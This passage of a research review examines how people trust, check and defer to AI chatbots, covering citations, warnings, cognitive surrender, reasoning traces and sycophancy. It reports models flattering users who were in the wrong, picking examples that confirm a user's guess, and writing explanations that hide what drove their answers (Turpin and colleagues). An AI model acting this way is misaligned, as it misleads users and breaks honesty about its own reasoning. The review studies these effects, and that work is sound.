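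Warmth may have a similar effect, though the evidence is weaker. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw a neutral chatbot, and others saw a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When the answer was wrong, the odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. The estimated effect was nearly the same when the answer was right, but it narrowly missed statistical significance both there and across all answers combined. If the effect is real, warmth probably makes people more willing to agree with the chatbot in general, not just when it is wrong.

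### Citations, ratings and warnings

A citation raises trust in an answer even when nobody follows it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask ChatGPT-4 ten questions of their own in March 2024 and rate how much they trusted each answer. The answers came with no links, one link or five. Some participants got links from a web search for pages matching the answer, and others got random links from other people's questions. The search took place after ChatGPT had answered, so even the matching pages were not its sources. People trusted answers with links more, but five links raised trust no more than one. The paper reports that even random links raised trust, though less than relevant ones.

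Participants hovered over a link, which displayed its web address, for only about 10 per cent of the answers that had links (193 of 1,976). Even then, they may not have checked the source, since an address doesn't reveal whether the page supports the answer. When participants looked at random links, they rated the answers 7.55 out of 10 on average, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without links. A bad citation may therefore raise ratings only when readers don't look at it, although those who looked may also have been more doubtful from the start.

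Li and Aral also found that links increased trust, and in their experiment broken or invented references increased it as much as valid ones. Other additions to an AI answer changed trust too, though they gave no information about the answer's accuracy. A line stating what share of users had found the answer helpful raised trust when the share was high and lowered it when the share was low, though the researchers had picked the numbers at random. Trust fell when colours marked how confident the model was in each passage, even when some passages were green for high confidence.

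General warnings seem to have very little effect on trust. In October 2023, 508 people in Germany read a correct chatbot conversation about nanoparticles in sunscreen, some of them after a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be poor. The notice did not detectably change how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. More than half failed a question about whether they had seen such a notice, but excluding them did not change the result. A warning that applies equally to every answer also doesn't help readers decide which ones to doubt. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, mention an earlier experiment in which the chatbot's assertiveness affected trust but disclaimers did not.

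### Whether to check

Participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues seem to have decided whether to check a chatbot's answers mostly by habit, rather than by weighing the effort of each check against the loss it might prevent. They could use other websites, and a browser extension recorded which ones they visited. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited at least one page other than an AI tool on every one of the six questions, while 63 did so on none. Whether the chatbot was right or wrong made no detectable difference to whether people looked elsewhere, so they were not directing their checks at the answers that needed them.

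People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check. Their trust helped them when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong. People also checked more, and rejected the chatbot's answer more often, when they thought a question was too hard for it. But they were about as likely to reject a right answer for this reason as a wrong one. (They rated the difficulty after answering, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made.)

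Visiting ordinary web pages was not associated with higher accuracy, but the researchers had chosen questions on which web sources conflict, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the most common wrong answer in the search results. Someone who looked it up could easily find it confirmed. Consulting another AI tool was associated with higher accuracy, mainly when the first chatbot had been right. Almost nobody used the chatbot's own links, which made up 1 per cent of the ordinary pages people visited.

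Those who never checked were not necessarily careless. A correct answer earned ten pence, and the study paid £12.50 an hour, so even a check that was certain to turn a wrong answer into a right one was worth making only if it took less than about 29 seconds. But the researchers had excluded people who accepted every answer and finished in under five minutes, so the remaining participants may have been more careful than average.

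People check an AI's answer much more often when the evidence is close at hand. In earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, people clicked on them between 10 and 28 per cent of the time. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, with two short documents containing the evidence one click away on the same screen. Sixty-four per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants used the AI's verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent when it was wrong. The instructions probably contributed to these results, since they asked people to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research, and described the evidence as reasonably reliable.

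Some participants also saw a written explanation of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty. Neither kind changed how often they followed right or wrong verdicts, but both reduced reading. Without an explanation, 83 per cent of people opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups that had one. People who trusted the AI more also relied less on the evidence. The study reports a correlation of 0.425 between trust and following the AI, but this figure needs caution because the paper also reports negative correlations within each of its three groups. The groups followed the AI about equally often, so differences between them can't explain the contradiction, and one set of figures may be wrong.

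A chatbot can also offer users a way to check its answers. Liao and Sundar gave some participants a small warning icon, some an optional button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, and some a button they had to press before continuing. The icon alone was not enough to lower trust. Nearly half of those with the optional button used it, and trust fell only among them. People who choose to click may already be more sceptical, a problem that the required button avoids. The assistant gave everyone false information, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement, and the experiment can't show whether people who check a correct answer keep trusting it.

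Degachi and colleagues tried to get people to open sources by varying how warm and formal the chatbot's persona was. They saw some sign that this affected how often people used the source pages, but with 57 participants the result is only suggestive.

### Saying "I don't know"

Someone who can't tell whether an answer is right can still suspend judgment. Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 participants to test whether access to AI makes people less willing to do so. Every experiment used the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as which vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Online text rarely mentions such details, and the researchers used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that nearly always got them wrong. (Its answer for Monica was a Fiat 500, but she drives a blue Toyota Aygo.) They wanted bad advice because people who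 receive good advice can sensibly follow it and have no reason to say "I don't know".

In Study 1a, half the participants could ask the live model the questions, but it failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. The later studies used recordings of its wrong answers instead. Study 2 added payment for some participants, who gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one, and got nothing for suspending judgment. Everyone in that study also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Study 3 dropped the confidence rating, in case it had encouraged guessing, and reminded people of the payment at every question. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

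| Study | Participants | Payment for accuracy | Suspended, without AI | Suspended, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
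| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In every study, people with access to AI almost stopped suspending judgment. In Study 2, unpaid participants without AI were right on 28 per cent of the questions, suspended judgment on 17 per cent, and were wrong on 55 per cent. Those with AI were wrong on 89 per cent, so they were right on at most 11 per cent. Because access was assigned at random, this fall in correct answers means that the AI didn't only answer questions on which people would have suspended judgment, but also led some people to give up answers they would otherwise have got right. Average confidence was 29.6 without AI, which roughly matched people's accuracy, and 75.9 with AI, which was more than seven times their accuracy.

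Payment made people rely less on the AI. Paid participants asked for its answer less often in Studies 2 and 3, and payment improved accuracy among those with AI in all three studies that tested it. In Study 4, participants with AI couldn't avoid seeing its advice, but payment still doubled their accuracy from 7 to 14 per cent, so those who were paid must have overruled the advice more often. Without AI, payment improved accuracy only in Study 2.

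Payment did much less to increase "I don't know" answers. It had no detectable effect on them in Study 2. In Studies 3 and 4 it raised their rate among people with AI by about six percentage points, but the rate was still more than 30 points lower than among people without AI. The researchers had predicted that access to AI would weaken payment's effect on these answers, but they found no sign of this in any study. Payment also did little to correct overconfidence, and paid participants with AI still had an average confidence of 73.5.

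The paid participants, including those without AI, would have done better to admit ignorance more often. Because a wrong answer lost as much money as a right one gained, answering was worthwhile only when the answer was more likely right than wrong. Based on the averages from Study 2, people without AI lost about 8 cents over the six questions, and people with AI lost about 38 cents. Someone who left every question blank would have lost nothing.

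Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough. Their results also fit a simpler account, in which the threshold stays the same and people answer because they believe the AI has told them the answer. That would explain the high confidence ratings. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether the cause is trust in the AI, the ease of committing to an available answer, or the answer's fluency.

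The explanation matters for judging how foolish the participants were. The researchers argue that following the AI can't have been sensible delegation, because its advice was usually wrong. But someone whose chatbot usually gets such things right had some reason to accept "a Fiat 500", even though it was wrong. The researchers also contrast their results with the usual finding that people move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice. In those studies, people normally have an opinion before they get the advice. Many of the film participants probably had none, which would have made them readier to accept what the AI said.

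People can withhold judgment when they see an AI's answer. In the fact-checking study, participants declined to use nearly two-thirds of the AI's wrong verdicts. They had the evidence beside the answer, and their task was to judge the AI rather than answer a quiz question.

The experiments measure how people respond to bad advice, not how much harm AI does in ordinary use. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues put the same six questions to three newer models. All three got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong, but by the researchers' answer key, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave acceptable answers to the other five, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to three of them. A person who copied ChatGPT-5.5 would have got five right, compared with fewer than two for the average participant without AI. For that person, answering would have been better than suspending judgment on every question except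 the one about the vehicle. Nobody has yet tested how often people would suspend judgment on that question after getting five good answers.

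## How people hand reasoning over to AI

The film questions in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues asked for facts that people can't work out by reasoning, such as which car Monica drives. But people also accept wrong answers from AI to problems they could have solved themselves. Some let the AI reason for them, while others read its reasoning and find it convincing, even when they know something that counts against it.

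### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents first. But a 10-cent ball would mean a bat at $1.10 and a total of $1.20. If the ball costs x, the bat costs x + $1.00, so:

x + (x + $1.00) = $1.10

2x = $0.10

x = $0.05

The ball costs 5 cents. The question is the classic example from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every problem has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right one that takes a little thought. Solving this one takes some algebra, but a single addition rules out the wrong answer.

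In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles of this type to test how readily people let an AI think for them. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments with 1,372 people. Each person attempted seven puzzles, for a total of 9,593 trials.

Some participants worked alone, while others had a chat window next to the puzzle and could use OpenAI's GPT-4o as they liked. When someone asked about the puzzle on the screen, hidden instructions made GPT-4o give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short justification. It behaved normally on any other subject.

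In the first experiment, the 238 people with a chat window consulted it on just over half of their puzzles. When they did, they adopted its answer 93 per cent of the time if it was right and 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong. The table gives the share of puzzles that people solved in each experiment.

| | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
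| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The Study 2 figures with AI include only people who consulted it at least twice, so AI's effect looks larger in that row than in the others. In Studies 2 and 3, everyone had the chat window for all puzzles but one, and the figures without AI come from that puzzle.

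In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, access to an AI assistant raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong, compared with having no assistant. They call this pattern cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition and deliberation.

The 80 per cent figure overstates how gullible people were. The assistant's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of anyway, and those without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many who followed the bad advice would have made the same mistake alone. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, although people consulted the assistant on only 52.8 per cent of the puzzles. If it made no difference when they didn't consult it, it led to about 27 fewer correct answers for every 100 times they did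 (14.3 / 0.528). People adopted the wrong answer in about 80 of those 100 cases, so the AI was responsible for roughly a third of these errors.

### Confidence, and who followed bad advice

In Study 1, people with the assistant were also more confident in their answers than people who worked alone, by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale (77.0 versus 65.3). Their accuracy, averaged over right and wrong advice, was only about 5 points higher. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the assistant were not detectably less confident.

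In Study 3, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle. Their ratings were again higher with AI, and about the same whether the AI's answer was right or wrong. The ratings were still somewhat informative, because a rating 10 points higher went with 22 per cent higher odds of being right.

Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its bad advice. In Study 1, each standard-deviation increase in trust multiplied the odds of adopting a wrong answer by about 3.5. Participants who did better on a short test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had much lower odds of adopting one. Those who enjoy effortful thinking used the AI chat less and did better when it was wrong, but once they consulted it, they were not reliably better than others at resisting its errors.

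The result for intelligence has two possible explanations. Intelligent people may be less inclined to let an AI think for them, or they may be just as inclined but find it easier to see that 10 cents can't be right. If the second explanation is correct, intelligence would give people little protection on a subject they know nothing about. In Study 2, trust was the only one of the three traits that predicted whether people followed the assistant after consulting it, but that analysis combined right and wrong advice.

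### Hurry, payment and feedback

In Study 2, about half of the 485 participants had a 30-second limit for each puzzle. They consulted the assistant on 50 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 54 per cent for participants without a limit, so time pressure did not make people consult it more often.

Shaw and Nave conclude that accurate AI can buffer the effects of time pressure. Frequent users who had a time limit and received correct answers from the AI solved 71.3 per cent of the puzzles, far more than people working alone without a limit. But the evidence that accurate AI makes a time limit less harmful is mixed. The limit lowered frequent users' scores by 8.7 points when the advice was right, compared with 17.5 points for people who rarely or never used the assistant. However, participants chose how much to use it, so these groups may have differed in other ways. When the researchers pooled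 all their data, the limit lowered scores by 13.5 points both without AI and with accurate AI.

Payment and feedback had a clearer effect. Of the 450 participants in Study 3, 238 earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected the assistant's wrong answers 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent in the other group, and followed its right answers slightly more often. This is a rare case of people rejecting more bad advice without also rejecting more good advice.

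The researchers always combined payment with feedback, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Payment gives people a reason to think harder, while feedback lets them discover that the assistant is often wrong, which would make them more cautious.

Even so, wrong advice remained costly. It lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the group without payment or feedback and by about 19 points in the group with them, whose members would have solved more puzzles alone. Averaged over right and wrong advice, the paid group solved 63.3 per cent of the puzzles with the assistant and 64.2 per cent without it. An assistant that was right half the time was therefore of no use to people who were trying hard. (The figures without AI are rough, because each person contributed only one puzzle.)

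### Is AI a third system of thought?

Shaw and Nave explain their results by extending a theory that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The theory distinguishes System 1, which is fast and intuitive, from System 2, which is slow and deliberate. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, System 1 gives the answer 10 cents, and System 2 does the addition and finds the mistake. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, which is automated reasoning outside the brain that draws on large amounts of data and responds to the person using it.

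In Shaw and Nave's theory, a person can reach an answer by several routes. In cognitive offloading, the person keeps thinking and gives the AI part of the work, as when using a calculator partway through a longer problem. In cognitive surrender, the person has at most a brief intuition, asks the AI and adopts its answer without checking. In autopilot, the person asks the AI without even having an intuition first. People can also mix these routes, for example by checking an answer before adopting it. Shaw and Nave regard automation bias as specific errors in using automated aids, and surrender as a broader dependence in which the person stops deliberating.

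The experiments don't test these distinctions very well, because they recorded people's answers and not their thinking. When people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, the researchers counted them as surrendering if they adopted its answer (73.2 per cent of cases across the studies) and as offloading if they rejected it and got the puzzle right (19.7 per cent). In the remaining cases, people rejected the assistant's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. Under this scheme, someone who read the assistant's justification closely and was persuaded would count as having surrendered, while a person who ignored its answer and solved the puzzle alone would count as having offloaded, even though she had handed over nothing.

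It is also doubtful that the results call for a third system. Psychologists already disagree about the first two, as Shaw and Nave acknowledge. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, for example, argue that intuitive and deliberate judgments follow common principles. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2022) objects to the assumption that people can reach some answers only by deliberating, and to the usual accounts of how people switch between the two modes. If the boundary between the two systems is unclear, a theory that adds a third has the same problem.

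Chiriatti and colleagues instead call AI System 0. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, explains that in this view AI directs people's attention before and beneath conscious thought. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (2026) describes a workshop on this idea whose participants also discussed search engines and recommendation systems, which people have used for decades without psychologists counting them as a system of thought. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a similar transfer of thinking in terms of only a person and an external system. For belief offloading to occur, among other conditions, the AI's suggestion must play an essential part in forming a belief, and the person must then act on it.

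A simpler account is that people readily take advice when it is quick, free and well written. A friend who whispered answers during the test would also be outside the participant's brain and would respond to questions. Shaw and Nave compared AI with no help, so their experiments can't show that people surrender to an AI more than they would to a friend. Shaw and Nave expected feedback to weaken deference if people were relying mainly on how accurate the assistant seemed. Rejections of wrong advice doubled, which at least partly fits the simpler account. "System 3" may still be a useful name for a resource that people now use constantly, but the evidence for cognitive surrender doesn't depend on it.

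### When surrender makes sense

Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best policy. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave says it makes sense to surrender to AI when it is right, which it often is. But users don't know in advance when it is right, so a more practical test is whether the AI is more reliable than they are on the kind of question they are asking, and whether they could catch its errors with reasonable effort.

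By this test, the participants were less foolish than the results suggest. Copying every answer from the assistant would have solved 50 per cent of the puzzles, slightly more than the 45.8 per cent people solved alone in Study 1. Participants also had some reason to expect better, since the researchers had to secretly instruct the model to give wrong answers. Except in the paid group of Study 3, nothing depended on the result, so even a few seconds of checking brought no reward. But if the puzzle had been a bill they had to pay, it would have been well worth adding up two prices to check it.

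Deferring to AI can make sense for a single question but still do harm as a habit. In the same conversation, Shaw describes how people might slide from offloading into surrender. They come to trust the AI on a task such as coding, where they can see whether the result works. They then consult it about their mental health, where errors are harder to notice and its success at coding is little evidence of its reliability. Nave adds that people may gradually lose the ability to think deeply if they give everything only minimal thought. The experiments lasted only seven puzzles, so they do not test either prediction.

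### From explanations to reasoning traces

People can also adopt an AI's conclusion after reading its reasons. Many chatbots now show a reasoning trace, step-by-step text that appears before or beside the answer. Developers train models to produce this text mainly because it makes answers more accurate. Some interfaces show the whole trace, while others show a summary, which a smaller model may have written, or just a label such as "evaluating".

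Studies up to 2023 gave mixed results on whether explanations calibrate people's trust in AI. Researchers had expected them to, because users could accept answers with good reasons and reject those with bad ones. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced people's overreliance on an AI when solving difficult mazes, where checking the AI's route took much less effort than finding one.

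### Agreeing with an AI that lacks the key fact

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning affects people who know something the AI does not. Their 752 participants played hiring managers and predicted which candidates a firm would hire, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. They could first study ten past decisions. For each candidate, they decided on their own, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again.

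In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI saw the same ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, as if they had met the candidate in person. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating, which was the most important of the three. In the formula that generated the outcomes, each extra point multiplied the odds of being hired by about 2.7 for education, 3.3 for experience and 4.5 for personality fit.

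Before each recommendation, one group saw only the words "AI is thinking", a second saw a short piece of reasoning, and a third saw a longer version with three arguments for the same recommendation. Seeing the reasoning made people agree with the AI more, including when they knew what it was missing. In the second half, final decisions matched the AI's recommendation 77.3 per cent of the time without reasoning, 81.3 per cent with the short version and 81.7 per cent with the long one. The two versions had about the same effect, although earlier research on persuasion suggests that longer arguments should be more convincing.

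Visible reasoning also reduced how much people gained from their private knowledge. Learning about personality fit improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points for people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 points for those who saw the short version and 15.0 for those who saw the long one. "Crowds out" is a strong term for this, since people who saw the long version still got more than four-fifths of the benefit. Part of the difference may also arise because visible reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first half, which left them less room to improve.

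The rise in agreement is harder to explain away, because these participants had made their own decision before they saw the AI's and knew exactly which fact it lacked. On the total evidence view, that fact should have counted heavily against the AI's recommendation. Similarly, the engineer might be too impressed by a chatbot's well-organised case for moving to Lisbon, even if she knew the chatbot had no information about her father's forgetfulness.

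The experiment used an artificial formula, and participants never learned whether their decisions were correct. They also couldn't tell the AI about personality fit and ask it to revise its answer, as a chatbot user could. Chen and colleagues suggest studying conversations in which people do this.

### More trust, but no better answers

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 Americans ten logic problems like those in the law school entrance exam. In one, participants had to pick the statement that most closely parallels Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. A good candidate is "Jumbo shrimp may not actually be very big", because it also says that something may lack the quality in its name. Participants had to consult an AI at least once on each problem, and the researchers chose problems on which it was right exactly half the time.

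One group saw only the AI's answers. A second saw each answer with a summary of the reasoning, and a third saw the full trace and then had to press a button to reveal the answer.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

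Summaries raised trust but did not help people solve more problems. Participants in all three groups did better than the AI's score of five, so they didn't simply copy its answers. But they overestimated their own scores by about two problems. Both kinds of reasoning made the exchange more enjoyable. People who enjoyed it more also overestimated their scores more, and this link was stronger than the one between trust and overestimation. Fernandes and colleagues think people may mistake a smooth, engaging exchange for a sign that they are doing well. The link is only a correlation, however, and people may have enjoyed the task more because they thought they were doing well.

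People who saw full traces did worst, but the traces may not be the cause. The other two groups used GPT-5, whose full reasoning is not available, so the researchers gave the trace group a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. The two models were equally accurate on the ten problems, but their writing may have differed in other ways, and only the trace group had to press a button to get the answer. The comparison between answers alone and summaries is easier to interpret because both of those groups used GPT-5.

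Afterwards, 35 per cent of participants who saw full traces said they had mostly taken the AI's answers, and 21 per cent said they had worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the AI's. Among those who saw summaries, the shares were 28 and 29 per cent. Some found the full traces too long, and one had asked the chatbot to "dumb it down". Participants who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking more when working with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did.

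Fernandes and colleagues recommend having users reason for themselves before they see the AI's reasoning or answer, an approach related to what researchers call cognitive forcing. The hiring experiment suggests this may not be enough, because its participants had to decide first and the AI's visible reasoning still swayed them.

### What readers notice in a line of reasoning

The quality of an AI's reasoning can still affect whether people accept its answers. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 68 people look up six factual claims with a chatbot. Each answer came with either sound or deliberately flawed reasoning. Participants accepted 94 per cent of the answers with sound reasoning and 86 per cent of those with flawed reasoning. They also trusted the information less when the reasoning was flawed.

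This shows that some people notice flawed reasoning, but not that noticing it protects them from wrong answers. In the example the researchers give, the chatbot correctly answers that Miami is not on the West Coast, even though its reasoning places Miami in California. Someone who rejected the answer because of that error would have rejected a true statement. It is sensible to become suspicious of the chatbot after such an error, and then to check the answer against a map.

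A sentence about certainty had a similar effect to a flaw in the reasoning. The researchers ended the reasoning for some claims with a statement that the model was confident in it, and for others with a statement that it was unsure, regardless of whether the reasoning was sound. People accepted 96 per cent of the answers with a confident ending, 91 per cent of those with no such statement and 84 per cent of those with an unsure ending. Although the statements gave no information about the soundness of the reasoning, several participants said that statements of uncertainty helped them decide how much to trust the AI.

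The study found no difference between showing the reasoning at once, after a delay or at the press of a button. Each of these groups had only 22 or 23 people, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

### Why visible steps invite deference

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that reasoning traces might lead people to defer to AI because phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" encourage readers to see the program as something that thinks. This alone does not make them defer, since people don't defer to everyone who can think. Readers defer when they also believe that the AI thinks better than they do. Many already regard machines as precise and objective, and a trace adds the appearance of human understanding.

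People may also generalise too far. A doctor who sees a program reliably detect pneumonia on chest scans may assume that it is good at diagnosis in general, because a person with that skill usually would be. Thinking of the program as humanlike makes this inference more tempting. In an earlier study that the paper describes, some participants who saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

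The argument is theoretical, but some evidence fits it. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks, people who attribute knowledge or intelligence to an AI tend to take its advice more often. Those who attribute emotions to it take its advice slightly less often, and seeing it as conscious has no positive link with taking its advice. This supports the claim that people defer to what seems competent rather than to whatever seems human. It doesn't show that seeing an AI as intelligent causes people to take its advice, because they may come to see it as intelligent after its advice has served them well.

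*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* concludes that people should be discouraged from asking models to give reasons for their outputs. This may be good advice when people use an AI as a source, since a record of accuracy is better evidence than a fluent justification. But it would remove most of the benefit of using an AI as a reasoning partner. If the engineer can't ask why a chatbot thinks she should stay in America, she gets its conclusion without any reasons to think through.

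### When seeing the steps could help

Visible reasoning can help a user judge an answer if checking a step takes less effort than solving the problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues' hard mazes met this condition. The law school problems probably did not. People who saw summaries took an average of 59 minutes, compared with 43 for those who saw only answers, and solved no more problems. (They also had extra questions to answer about the reasoning, which accounts for some of the difference.)

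Testing an AI's answer against the original problem can reveal mistakes that are easy to miss when reading its reasoning. An assistant might explain the bat-and-ball puzzle by writing that $1.10 minus $1.00 leaves 10 cents. The subtraction is correct, but it treats $1.00 as the price of the bat, when it is the difference between the two prices. Putting 10 cents back into the puzzle exposes the error. An explanation that includes this test is more useful than one that gives only the steps leading to the answer. But people also have to do the check, and most of Shaw and Nave's participants accepted wrong answers that they could have tested in seconds.

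Expertise makes it easier to check an AI's reasoning. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions. AI explanations made laypeople more prone to automation bias, while experienced doctors were more resistant to wrong advice. Doctors can compare each step of an explanation with what they know about skin disease, while laypeople can judge little more than whether it reads well.

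A model's explanation may also need to reflect how the model produced its answer, and often it doesn't. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions whose correct option was always "(A)". This made the models more likely to choose (A) on a new question, even when it was wrong. Their explanations gave plausible arguments for the chosen option and did not mention the pattern.

This matters less when the argument is enough to establish the conclusion. A valid solution to the bat-and-ball puzzle proves that the ball costs 5 cents, however the model arrived at it. It matters more when the reader uses the explanation to judge whether to trust the system, or when the steps support the conclusion without proving it. Suppose a chatbot recommends the Lisbon job because the engineer's first message sounded keen, but lists salary and career prospects as its reasons. She can confirm both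 points and still not learn why the chatbot recommended the job. Even an accurate account of how a model reached a wrong answer helps only if the reader recognises the mistake.

Her tax question is easier to check. She could not tell from a fluent defence of the 183-day rule that it was the wrong rule. But if the chatbot names the physical presence test and links to the IRS page, she can read the requirement and count her days abroad.

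## What an agreeing or disagreeing AI does to judgment

When the engineer shows a chatbot her plan for the family, the exchange is useful partly because the chatbot might object. If it approves, the more likely it was to approve of a bad plan, the less its approval should raise her confidence.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Suppose a woman is 60 per cent sure that her husband could find work in Lisbon within a year. She tells this to an AI partner that endorses 90 per cent of right views and 30 per cent of wrong ones. Of 1,000 views she holds with this confidence, 600 are right and 400 are wrong. The partner endorses 540 of the right ones and 120 of the wrong ones. An endorsed view is therefore right in 540 of 660 cases, so if the partner endorses hers, she should be about 82 per cent sure.

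A more agreeable partner endorses 95 per cent of right views and 85 per cent of wrong ones, or 570 right views and 340 wrong ones. Its approval should therefore raise her confidence only to about 63 per cent (570/910). If she mistakes it for the first partner, she will be 82 per cent sure of views that are right 63 per cent of the time. Its rare objections deserve more attention. It objects to 30 right views and 60 wrong ones, so an objection should lower her confidence to 33 per cent.

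Researchers call an AI sycophantic when it agrees with users or flatters them regardless of the merits. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models approve of what people have done. The study used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in every post, but the models cleared the writer in 51 per cent of cases on average. In one example, described by the news site The Decoder, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

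If the readers were right, approval from such a model is weak evidence that a writer behaved well. Even if the model approved of every writer who was in the right, it would also approve of 51 per cent of those in the wrong, so approval would be only about twice as likely for right conduct as for wrong. For someone 60 per cent sure they were right, that would justify raising their confidence to 75 per cent at most.

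These models date from 2025 or earlier, but a newer one shows a similar tendency. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 conflicts, each told once from each side, and in 25 per cent of them it found neither narrator at fault. Sometimes nobody is at fault, so not all of these verdicts are mistakes. Still, retelling a quarrel from the other person's side is an easy way to test whether an AI would support whoever tells the story.

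### Examples chosen to fit a guess

An AI can also mislead people by giving them only evidence that fits what they already think. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this with a version of a classic puzzle in which 557 people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to find the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but a natural first guess is that they go up by two. If someone tells a chatbot this guess and it offers 8, 10, 12, that seems to confirm the guess. But a chatbot that picks examples to fit the guess would offer one like this whether the guess was right or wrong.

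Batista and Griffiths prove that this would mislead even a perfectly rational person who assumed that the examples came from the true rule. Each new example would make that person more confident. But across a large group of such people, the share holding each guess would stay the same on average, so the group would get no closer to the truth.

In the experiment, people saw two further examples and revised their guess at the rule after each. The rule was found by 29.5 per cent of people who saw random sets of even numbers, compared with 8.4 per cent when the chatbot chose examples to fit their guess and 5.9 per cent when GPT-5.1 followed its default behaviour. The default chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic.

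Of the people shown examples chosen to contradict their guesses, 14.1 per cent found the rule, about half the rate among those shown random examples. This may be because a contradicting example such as 2, 8, 14 rules out "goes up by two" but not "goes up in equal steps", whereas a random example can rule out several wrong guesses at once. More people dropped out of the random group, which may exaggerate the difference.

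### What approval does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments on how an AI's approval affects people. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined being in a quarrel where Reddit readers had blamed them, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on scales of about seven.

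| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, source label varied | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
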